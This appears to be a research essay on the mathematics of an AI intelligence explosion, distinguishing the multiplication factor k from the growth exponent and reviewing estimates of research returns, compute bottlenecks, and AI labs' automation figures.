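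Near the threshold, a small error in s causes a large error in the multiplier. If s is estimated at 0.9, give or take 0.05, the multiplier could be anywhere from about 7 to 20. If the margin is 0.1, the multiplier could be anywhere from 5 upward, with no limit.

The multiplier also takes time to build up. If AI suddenly becomes useful enough to give a loop with s = 0.9, the growth rate rises to 1.9 times its old level after one round, then to 2.7, 3.4 and 4.1 times after the next three. The growth rate takes about 21 rounds to get nine-tenths of the way to its final level, or more than ten years if a round lasts six months. Progress would accelerate throughout those years, just as it would with s above one. At s = 0.6, the build-up takes only about four rounds.

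If the outside inputs stopped growing, AI progress would keep accelerating on the existing chips and staff as long as s was above one. If s was below one, the growth rate would start to fall, and in Jones's equation it would keep falling towards zero, though efficiency would still rise.

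## Where arguments confuse the two numbers, and what this does to predicted speed

Converting between the factor and the exponent requires knowing what each round multiplies and how long it lasts. Arguments in ordinary prose often leave out both, so they can end up using evidence about one number to support a claim about the other. Writers who know the mathematics also make this mistake, sometimes in texts that correct it on a nearby page or in a footnote.

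### Inferring the factor from exponential growth

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky uses the example of a nuclear pile to define k as the average number of neutrons that one neutron leads to. A few pages later he estimates k for the world economy. He says growth over many decades has been roughly exponential and "has neither collapsed below exponential nor exploded above". From this he infers "a metaphorical k roughly equal to one", but slightly above it.

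The inference doesn't work for a pile. Any constant k above one makes the neutron level grow exponentially, whether k is the 1.0006 of Fermi's pile or the roughly 2.3 that Yudkowsky gives for a nuclear explosion. Exponential growth therefore shows that k is steady and above one, but not how far above. No constant k can make growth faster than exponential. The growth exponent, p, determines whether growth is slower than exponential, exponential or faster, so the economic record suggests, at first sight, a p of about one. A reader who tried to write out the mathematics in an online comment ran into the same problem, finding that the running total grew linearly at k = 1 and that no value of k made it grow faster than exponentially.

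On a charitable reading, k is the return on a short round of reinvestment. Suppose the economy grows by 3 per cent a year. If a round lasts a year, k is 1.03, which is roughly one. If a round lasts a month, k is 1.0025. But if a round lasts 20 years, about the time it takes to raise and train a new scientist, k is 1.81. All three values describe the same economy, so k is roughly one only if the chosen round is short.

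The next step in the argument is that there is no reason to expect anything different when thinking moves from carbon to silicon. But if k is a factor, the growth rate also depends on T, the length of a round, and silicon might change T a great deal. With k still at 1.03 and rounds of a month instead of a year, the economy would double in about two years instead of 23. If the number is really an exponent of one, the growth rate doesn't depend on capability, and the doubling time should stay the same. Yet in the combustion scenario that goes with this argument, the doubling time falls to between a month and a year. The extra speed would have to come from something else, such as cheaper AI labour.

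Past exponential growth does not by itself show that p = 1, because the number of researchers was growing too. In Jones's equation, a research workforce that grows at a steady rate produces exponential growth in technology whether the returns to research, r, are 0.5 or 2. Once AI does all the research on fixed hardware, progress slows if r is 0.5 and accelerates if r is 2. Distinguishing these cases in the historical record requires comparing how fast technology grew with how fast the workforce grew.

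Yudkowsky presented the inference as the argument for a position he attributed to Hanson, not as his own view. He called the k metaphorical and warned that each scenario involves "large numbers of auxiliary assumptions" and that the steps from argument to scenario are open to dispute. His own case for an explosion concludes that an AI's growth curves should be "sharply above human growth curves", which could mean a steeper exponential or a hyperbola. So the economic argument is best read as a loose use of the letter k, and little in the rest of the paper depends on it. But a reader could easily conclude that a small k gives exponential growth and a large k gives faster-than-exponential growth, which is false for any constant k.

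### A savings account and a pile of uranium

The same commenter was also puzzled that, judged by k alone, a savings account should be more explosive than the uranium pile. Money in a savings account has a k of about 1.02, while the comment gives the pile's k as 1.006 (Yudkowsky's figure is 1.0006). The commenter knew this couldn't be right and concluded that the model had to include time as well as investment.

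The missing quantity is the generation time, the length of one round. The savings account's factor covers a one-year round, and its balance doubles in 35 years. The pile's factor covers an average round of about a tenth of a second, and its neutron level doubled in two minutes, about nine million times as fast. The pile's factor would be a number with about 79,000 digits if stated per year, and the account's would be about 1.00000000006 if stated per tenth of a second.

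It is a mistake to infer speed from the multiplication factor k without knowing T, the length of a round. The mistake is harder to notice in AI research than with savings accounts or reactors, because no one has an intuition for how long a round of AI research lasts. For example, each improvement to an AI system might lead to 1.5 further improvements of the same size. If the loop runs through the design of new chips and takes three years, capability measured in those improvements doubles about every five years. If it runs through changes to training methods and takes a month, capability doubles in 51 days. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) quotes Yudkowsky's 2013 forecast that an intelligence explosion would last "months or years, or days or seconds". We should expect a range that wide from an argument that establishes that k is above one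 but leaves T open.

### Fizzling and fading

Yudkowsky uses "fizzle" to mean dying out, while Eth and Davidson use it to mean slowing down. Forethought uses it in a third sense when it asks how much progress there will be "before the intelligence explosion fizzles out", referring to an explosion that has already happened and is slowing down as software nears its limits.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write that when r is below one, "AI progress fades over time". This is correct if it refers to the growth rate, but readers could easily take it to mean that progress stops, or that automation brings no speed-up unless r exceeds one. Neither follows, because progress can continue while its growth rate falls, and r does not determine the jump in pace when AI takes over the research.

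At p = 0.9, an eightfold jump in pace would take 30 doublings of capability to wear off. If capability had been doubling once a year before the jump, those doublings would take 12.6 years instead of 30. A government that relaxed on learning that r was 0.8 would have misunderstood what r measures.

### "Singularity" as a word for rapid growth

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), uses "singularity" in its mathematical sense in the main text. A footnote adds that people commonly use the word for the outcome of any rapid AI takeoff, even one with only exponential growth. Both terms can also appear in the same press article. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes the claim "We are in the Singularity" and then notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers "the AI exponential".

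Taken literally, these phrases describe different futures, since only a mathematical singularity reaches infinity at a finite date. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra hardware, grows about ten times a year. They multiply yearly gains of 1.5 times from better chips, 2.5 times from more spending and 3 times from better algorithms. If these trends hold for a decade, effective compute grows ten-billion-fold. A hyperbola with p = 1.1 that started at the same growth rate would reach the same total in 3.9 years and become infinite five months later.

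Exponential growth at that rate would still change a great deal. Genewein and colleagues point out that even if spending on chips stopped rising, the compute cost of a given AI workload would fall by at least a factor of four each year. A job that needs a billion dollars of computing today would cost less than a thousand dollars in ten years. They expect this to turn much of the mental work AI can already do into a cheap commodity, even if the best systems stop improving. So the loose use of "singularity" doesn't necessarily exaggerate how much will change, but it does suggest that the change will keep accelerating, and exponential trends are not evidence of that.

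Genewein and colleagues are less careful with their references. They say that many intelligence explosion scenarios are based on the possibility of hyperbolic growth, and they cite Good's 1965 paper among them. Good gave no growth law, so his argument is as compatible with exponential growth as with hyperbolic growth. Genewein and colleagues do add that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption.

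### Full automation as a sufficient condition

Good argued that if a machine could design better machines, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. But machines can take over the design work without progress accelerating. Yudkowsky's optimising compiler can run on its own code without human help, yet its improvements still peter out, and in the economists' model research can slow down even when it is fully automated.

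Axios describes recursive self-improvement as the point at which AI can repeatedly help build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance. This definition has the same gap, because an AI could meet it even if each successor took longer to build than the last and brought a smaller gain.

The paper by Chan and colleagues matters here because its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. It ends with a warning: "Once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close." Olson (2026) reported it for Axios as *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, which changes the condition from an intelligence explosion to any self-improvement. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, some version of the self-improvement loop already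 operates, since AI companies report that AI speeds up their research, so if the headline were right, the window might already be closing.

Chan and colleagues avoid that mistake. They say full automation could trigger an explosion, but list four frictions that might prevent it: diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps that take a long time. They use the exponent's threshold, testing for acceleration by whether r exceeds one, and their supplement derives the same growth equation as the other economists. The supplement also uses the letter k, but for a constant that links research labour to software quality and has no connection to chain reactions.

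Chan and colleagues, however, define an intelligence explosion by its speed, as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less, and their definition uses neither number. With r slightly above one, research that starts slowly could take decades to accelerate that much. But if automation made a lab's research ten times as fast and the pace then fell gradually, the lab would compress years into months for quite a while, even with r below one. Chan and colleagues say in a note that such an explosion requires self-sustaining acceleration. I think this is right only if the jump in pace during automation counts as part of the acceleration.

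The worked example shows how much the predicted speed depends on the starting pace. It uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes p 1.39, so each doubling of software quality takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress is by then more than ten times as fast as today.

The same equation reaches infinity at about 19 months, less than two months after the tenfold mark. At ten times today's pace, software quality would double about every two weeks, but a training run can now take three months or more. Chan and colleagues say direct evidence about this friction is lacking. They mention much the same workarounds as Eth and Davidson, but don't know how much these would help.

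The 4.5 months is also today's doubling time, when human researchers still do much of the work, so the calculation leaves out any immediate speedup from automation. Chan and colleagues estimate, however, that a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that companies employ now. If automation made research eight times as fast on the first day, the nine doublings would take about two months instead of 17, even though r would be the same.

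### How long a thousandfold gain takes

The time to reach a given level of capability has a simple formula. Let D be the doubling time implied by the growth rate at the start, and let G be the gain, so that G is 1,024 for ten doublings. For any p other than one,

time = (D / ln 2) × (1 − G^(1−p)) / (p − 1)

The table sets D to one year for four values of p. The last row is a plain exponential with k = 1.5 and a round every three months.

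| Process | 32-fold gain | 1,024-fold gain | Millionfold gain | Blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.9 | 6.0 years | 14.4 years | 43 years | never |
| p = 1 | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | never |
| p = 1.1 | 4.2 years | 7.2 years | 10.8 years | 14.4 years |
| p = 1.5 | 2.4 years | 2.8 years | 2.9 years | 2.9 years |
| k = 1.5, quarterly rounds | 2.1 years | 4.3 years | 8.5 years | never |

The plain exponential reaches a thousandfold gain almost three years before the hyperbola with p = 1.1. It also reaches a 32-fold gain before the hyperbola with p = 1.5. It is faster at first because it starts with a doubling time of about five months instead of a year. The hyperbola with p = 1.1 overtakes it only after 12.5 years, when both have grown nearly 700-million-fold.

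Since every time in the formula is proportional to D, a faster start can make up for a lower exponent. Over a thousandfold gain, growth at p = 0.9 takes twice as long as growth at p = 1.1, so starting twice as fast cancels the difference. Over a millionfold gain, growth at p = 0.9 would have to start four times as fast. When the higher exponent is well above one, a modestly faster start can't make up the difference for long. At p = 1.5, for example, the second ten doublings together take about a month.

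A prediction of speed therefore needs at least the starting pace, the exponent, and the range over which the exponent holds. Knowing that the exponent is above one gives only partial information about one of these.

### Davidson and Houlden's forecast

Tom Davidson and Houlden built a model that keeps these quantities separate, in the Forethought report on how quick and big an intelligence explosion would be. The model begins when AI can do all of AI research, which they define as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The stock of compute then stays fixed. Better software supplies more research labour, which combines with compute for experiments to produce better software.

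The model has four inputs, and a simulation draws values for them at random, many times over.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to software's limits, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Returns to parallel labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speed-up is far smaller than the 900-fold increase in research labour. In a simple version of Davidson and Houlden's economic model, 30 times as many researchers make progress 2.8 times as fast, because they duplicate work and compete for compute. Thinking 30 times as fast multiplies the pace by another 5.5, for a total speed-up of about 15. In a survey, five researchers' answers implied a speed-up of 10 when they were asked about the total, and 28 when they were asked about each source of gains separately.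 Davidson and Houlden settled on 8 as the middle value, partly because earlier AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

Their r differs slightly from λ/β because it also allows for the limited role of labour when experiments need compute. They started from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and raised it to about 4, because better software makes AI more capable as well as cheaper, and because AI also improves after its main training. They then lowered it to 1.2 to allow for fixed compute and for returns that worsen over time. Adjustments that large rest on judgement, and the final figure could easily have been below one.

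The fourth input is how many times the pace of progress doubles when parallel labour doubles. The paper calls it p, but it is not the growth exponent. With the middle values, the growth exponent at the start is only 1.05, so each doubling takes about 3 per cent less time than the last.

The distance to the limits is the least certain input. Davidson and Houlden guess that AI training could become 100 to a million times as efficient before it matches human learning, and then improve by another factor of 10,000 to 10 billion. In the model, r falls by a fixed amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below one after a sixth of the doublings, so progress slows during most of a typical run.

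Davidson and Houlden forecast a probability of about 60 per cent that more than three years of AI progress will fit into less than one year, and about 20 per cent that more than ten years will. The unrounded results are 57 and 18 per cent, falling to 41 and 12 per cent for the same amounts of progress in four months or less. They ask readers to trust at most one significant figure. For scale, three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT from o3, a later OpenAI model trained to reason at length.

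One commenter on the report asked where the 60 per cent comes from and began with the case of r = 1. The model assumes that software has recently supplied half of AI progress, so three years of overall progress from software alone requires six years of software progress. With r fixed at one, the pace stays constant after the initial jump, so an initial speed-up above six is enough to fit those six years into less than one.

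Davidson and Houlden draw the initial speed-up from a range of 2 to 32, with each doubling equally likely, so it exceeds six about 60 per cent of the time. If r were known to be exactly one, the chance of three years of progress in one year would therefore be about 60 per cent, close to the full model's 57 per cent. Uncertainty about r raises the odds in some runs and lowers them in others, and for this outcome these effects nearly cancel.

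For more extreme outcomes, they don't cancel. With r fixed at one, the chance of three years of progress in four months would be about 21 per cent, roughly half the model's figure. Ten years of progress in four months would be impossible, because it would require a speed-up of 60. So an r above one matters most for forecasts of the fastest progress.

The next table shows how the two inputs trade off within one year. It uses the model's rule for doubling times, with recent software doubling every three months and returns to parallel labour of 0.3, but it holds r constant and leaves out the limit on software.

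| r | Initial speed-up | Software progress in the first year, in years at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 8 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 1.2 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 1.2 | 8 | blow-up after 11 months |
| 0.9 | 32 | 15 |

A loop with r = 0.9 and a speed-up of 8 just reaches six years of software progress, which count as three years of AI progress. A loop with r = 1.2 and a speed-up of 2 reaches little more than a third of that. But with a speed-up of 8, raising r from 0.9 to 1.2 changes the result from six years to infinity. The commenter similarly found that r matters somewhat more than the initial speed-up for the three-year forecast, but that a high or low speed-up can reverse the outcome when r is near one.

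Ten years of progress in one year is less likely because it usually needs both an r well above one and limits that are far enough away. The commenter thought each was only somewhat more likely than not, which makes the probability of both about a third if r stays constant until the limit, and about 20 per cent if r declines on the way. One of the model's authors agreed with this account and argued for a lower estimate, because even an r of 4 today might fall below one after a few factors of ten, long before software reached its limits. The model would keep r above one until much later.

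### Whether local approximation makes the confusion harmless

One could reply that it makes little difference whether someone calls growth over the next few years exponential or hyperbolic, as long as the forecast for those years is roughly right. These equations are all local approximations that will fail somewhere, and any smooth growth looks exponential over a short enough range.

For small gains and exponents near one, the reply is correct. A 32-fold gain takes 6.0 years if p = 0.9 and 4.2 years if p = 1.1. Davidson and Houlden's range for the initial speed-up spans a factor of 16, so a better estimate of that speed-up would improve a near-term forecast far more than finding out whether p is above or below one.

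But takeoff arguments are usually about much larger gains. Over a millionfold gain, the same two exponents give 43 and 10.8 years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* defends hyperbolic models as useful over a limited range, but only if they fit a substantial part of the path better than equally simple alternatives such as exponentials. That defence therefore depends on distinguishing hyperbolic from exponential growth.

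The reply also covers only mistakes about the shape of the curve. Someone who infers speed from k and ignores the generation time has the wrong slope from the start, so the approximation is poor over any range, however short.

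## What measurements of AI research show

Most attempts to measure the feedback loop estimate r, the returns to research, because researchers can calculate it from past data on software progress and research effort. None of the studies below counts how many further improvements each improvement leads to, so none measures the multiplication factor k directly. There is also very little evidence about the generation time T.

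### Estimating returns from past research

In Jones's equation, when research effort grows steadily, efficiency eventually grows r times as fast as effort, so you can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. Between 2012 and 2022, the efficiency of image recognition software doubled about every nine months. If research effort also doubled every nine months, r would be 1, and if effort took 18 months to double, r would be 2.

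Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, of the research group Epoch AI, made estimates of this kind in 2024 with a more careful statistical method. For computer vision, they measured effort by the number of researchers in the field. Eth and Davidson relied on these results in their report for Forethought. In 2025, Ho and Parker Whitfill made new estimates using the number of published papers.

| Software | Estimate by | Central r | Range |
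|---|---|---|---|
| computer vision | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| computer chess | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| reinforcement learning | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 1.6 | – |
| linear programming | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 1.1 | – |
| solvers for logic problems | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 3.5 | – |
| language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |

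Most of the central values are above one, but only one of the four ranges is entirely above one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the 2024 work the most detailed study of software returns to date. It reports that the returns may be high enough for hyperbolic growth, but that the evidence is inconclusive.

These ratios indicate only whether the growth exponent p would be above or below one if AI did all the research on fixed hardware and nothing else limited progress. Calculating p also requires β, and the estimates contain no information about T.

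Many of these figures measure training efficiency, but the size of an AI workforce depends on how efficiently trained models run. For language models, Eth and Davidson cite a doubling time of about eight months for training efficiency. The number of words a dollar buys from a model of fixed quality doubled about every 3.6 months, partly because hardware got cheaper and profit margins shrank. Eth and Davidson settled on a doubling time of six months for both kinds of efficiency.

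Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives most weight to running efficiency. It estimates that each year AI systems become about 2.5 times as efficient at a fixed set of tasks, while the number of staff at leading laboratories grows about 2.4-fold. These estimates give an r of 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

In Tadepalli's model, the share of research tasks that only people can do must also shrink fast enough to stop those tasks holding back the rest. The evidence for this comes from the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes a little under half of that growth to software. If research tasks vary in length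 as METR's test tasks do, each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the remaining work. The returns for this part of the model are 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22, and they too must exceed one.

When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 per cent of draws. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from past AI development. The more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker side in 80 per cent of draws. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

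Ho and Whitfill were sceptical of their own figures. Counting papers in one field misses ideas from other fields. The Transformer, the design behind most language models, uses "residual connections" that owe a lot to computer vision research, which a count of language papers leaves out. Counting only staff and computers at AI companies leaves out universities, where research has probably grown more slowly. Total effort would then have grown more slowly than company effort, and the true r could be higher. Their measure of output was also crude, because they had only an average rate of software progress for each field and had to assume it was constant.

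Better data wouldn't resolve their objections to the model. Economists designed Jones's equation for economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, but an intelligence explosion would multiply research effort by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation also treats better AI as more researchers, and no one knows how many extra researchers would match one smarter researcher. If intelligence matters more than numbers, r could be higher than the estimates. But if the output of research is intelligence rather than efficiency, that output has probably grown more slowly, which would make r lower.

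### Whether scarce compute blocks the loop

An r above 1 may not be enough if research needs ever more computing power for experiments. Ho and Whitfill studied OpenAI from 2022 to 2025, when each year its staff grew about 2.3-fold, its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold, and software efficiency roughly tripled. Measured against staff alone, r would be about 1.3. But they estimated that compute takes about two-thirds of research spending, and giving it that weight in research effort lowers r to just under 1.

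On fixed hardware the loop would be weaker still, because only labour's contribution to research effort could grow. If labour has a weight of one-third, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research effort by only 26 per cent. The strength of the loop, s, is then a third of r, which puts all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates below one.

This calculation assumes that researchers can partly make up for a lack of compute. If every researcher needed a fixed number of chips, adding AI researchers to fixed hardware would achieve nothing, whatever the value of r. If researchers could easily replace experiments with thought, fixed hardware would hardly slow them down.

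*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, 2025) tried to estimate how easily companies can substitute compute for researchers, using changes in the price of compute relative to labour. When compute gets cheaper, a company that can substitute easily should buy much more of it per researcher, and a company that needs a fixed mix should not. The estimates range from a fixed mix to fairly easy substitution, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

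Whether software alone could produce an explosion seems to depend on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If they do, Chan and colleagues write, the limited data suggest that it could not. Small experiments can sometimes stand in for large ones, and more research might make them better guides, but they may reveal little about what works at the largest scale. In 2024 OpenAI used about a tenth of its research compute for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. Experiments clearly matter to the company, but we can't tell from this how much progress would slow if its compute stopped growing.

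Compute could also block the loop if better algorithms help only in larger training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that methods for the initial training of language models had improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest scale. In the extreme case, better algorithms would soon stop adding capability if compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest, less pessimistically, that researchers had little reason to look for methods suited to small runs while compute was growing so fast. Human or AI researchers with fixed hardware might look for different methods and find them.

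### How close today's loop is to the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop as it works now, while people still do much of the research. They distinguish self-sustaining acceleration from an "intelligence explosion", which they define as capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Their calibration checks only for self-sustaining acceleration, so passing the threshold would not imply an intelligence explosion.

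To work out s, they need the three factors whose product has to exceed one. They assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes r, the returns to research, equal to 1. They measure the response of capability to efficiency with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score based on many benchmarks. A one per cent rise in efficiency adds about 0.065 points, and a tripling adds about seven. They have almost no evidence for the response of research effort to capability, so they work out how large it would have to be.

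A 1 per cent rise in efficiency raises capability by 0.065 points. With r at 1, research effort must then rise by 1 per cent to produce another gain of the same size. The threshold is therefore a rise in research effort of about 15 per cent for each point of capability. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

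Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the actual figure by starting from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point.

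Nine per cent is about 0.6 of the threshold, so s is roughly 0.6. A loop of that strength can't keep progress accelerating on its own, but once its effect has built up, it multiplies the growth from more staff and chips by about 2.5. The calculation doesn't include a generation time, so it doesn't show how long the build-up would take.

The fourfold figure is the weakest part of the estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It comes from a staff survey in Anthropic's report on another model, Claude Mythos Preview. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Over the same 16 points, those gains would be 2 to 4 per cent per point, which would give an s of about 0.15 to 0.3. Total research effort also rises proportionally less than staff productivity, because compute is an input too.

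But an average over 16 points may understate the latest gains. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return per point to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the return had risen steadily from zero, the latest point would be worth twice the average, or about 17 per cent, which is above the threshold. This example assumes that the fourfold gain is accurate, but it shows that the loop could have just passed the threshold even if the average is below it.

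The assumption that r is 1 is also uncertain. Published estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. In the table, research effort always grows threefold a year, and only the growth rate of efficiency varies.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r | Threshold per ECI point | s if the actual gain is 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% | 0.2 |
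| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% | 0.5 |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% | 0.6 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% | 0.7 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% | 1.2 |

The first three estimates cover only initial training, while the other two cover all the methods that go into a model. Under the highest estimate, the same 9 per cent would put the loop above the threshold. Research effort may also be growing more than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort would lower r unless efficiency also grew faster.

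Cunningham and colleagues give another way to estimate the missing factor. If a company spreads its research budget efficiently, the response of effort to capability equals the share of the budget spent on running AI researchers, multiplied by a number that measures the value of better models relative to more copies. Estimates of that number range from 0.15 to 0.3, but they rely on out-of-date data. At 0.3, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold. Companies have published almost nothing about this share.

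A loop that passes the threshold may also fall back below it, making the acceleration temporary. This could happen if AI improves only some of the algorithms that matter, or if an algorithm is close to its maximum efficiency. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

In a METR experiment, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found some improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Human labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed, though its returns fell much more slowly than the agents' did. The result is relevant to s because it measures the value of extra AI labour. It comes from a single run on one kind of task. If the same pattern held across AI research, a measurement taken during the cheap early gains would overstate how long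 the acceleration could last.

### The laboratories' own figures

AI companies mostly publish how much of their work AI does. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

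Neither share measures k or p. If AI took over 26 per cent of the staff's work at no cost, and the staff spent the saved time on the remaining work, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. This gain would happen only once and would be the same whether or not the research led to better AI. The share of code is even less informative, because if coding takes up a quarter of a researcher's time, automating 80 per cent of it makes research only 1.25 times as fast.

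Estimating the strength of the loop requires knowing how much research speeds up when AI improves. A rising share of work done by AI doesn't measure this, because staff may be handing over tasks that AI could already do. The speed at which AI becomes able to do more tasks does matter in Tadepalli's model. Anthropic sorted its research work into 378 categories and rated how far AI had automated each one, but it published only the totals, so Tadepalli couldn't use the ratings to estimate that speed.

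Other company figures have similar problems. Engineers at Anthropic merged roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but a line of code isn't a fixed amount of research progress. In April 2026 Anthropic found that Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the company's 2025 models. That suggests AI's research judgement is improving, but we can't calculate k, r, p or T from it without also knowing how much research speeds up when decisions improve.

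### Limits on what a measured exponent can show

Even accurate data would leave some questions open, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains. For example, the exponent depends on the scale used for capability, as the growth of chess ratings does. Suppose dA/dt = A^1.1, so the exponent is 1.1 at every level of A. If you record ln A instead, the local exponent, or elasticity of progress, is 0.1 × ln A, which starts near zero and doesn't pass one until A reaches about 22,000. The process and its blow-up date are the same on both scales.

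The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues largely avoids this problem. Stretching the capability scale makes capability respond more to efficiency and research effort respond less to each unit of capability, so the two changes cancel. They don't cancel when someone estimates an exponent directly from benchmark scores.

Some capability measures can reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. Ord gives the example of the average time a system runs before it makes a mistake, which becomes infinite when the system's success rate reaches 100 per cent.

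METR's time horizon is a similar measure. If it became infinite, AI systems could do the kinds of task in METR's tests perfectly, at any length. They might still be uncreative or bad at learning from experience, and other systems might do the same tasks with much less compute. So a time horizon that rose rapidly towards infinity would not show that AI research was about to do the same. This is also a reason to be cautious about Tadepalli's figure of 3.45, which depends on the growth of the time horizon.

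Ord also points out that an elasticity measured over a limited range can't show whether growth will reach infinity in a finite time. Suppose one loop has an exponent of 1.2 until capability has risen a thousandfold, and 0.8 after that. Its growth accelerates at first but never reaches infinity. A loop with the exponents reversed slows down at first, then reaches infinity in a finite time. Anyone who measured only the first thousandfold gain would make the wrong forecast for both.

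The record for language models is shorter. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the compute needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. People did nearly all the research for most of that time. Ord still counts a measured elasticity above one as some evidence for a blow-up, but he recommends also looking at how the elasticity is changing and how far the generation time could fall.

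### Data that would help

Much of the missing information exists only inside AI companies, or would require their help to collect:

- The growth of algorithmic efficiency in the laboratories' own models would help to determine r. Tadepalli calculates that knowing this rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether his model produces an explosion, more than knowing all the other inputs together.
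- A breakdown of research spending by staff, experiments and AI researchers would improve estimates of both r and s.
- A randomised trial that gave some research teams a better model than others would measure how research effort responds to capability, and so help to determine s.
- Trials that varied a team's staff and compute separately would show whether scarce compute weakens the loop. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.
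- Generation times would show how long each round takes. Ord suggests that governments could require laboratories to report them, especially for initial training and for later training by reinforcement learning.

Estimating k directly would require more detailed data showing which later improvements each improvement made possible and how large those later improvements were.

Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments would now be more useful than further analysis of historical data. But testing whether a new method works at the largest scale takes as much compute as a leading training run, and few organisations have that much. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring AI companies to report standard measures to them and to outside auditors. These measures include the pace of algorithmic progress, how companies divide their research spending, and how much long training runs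 and experiments slow progress.
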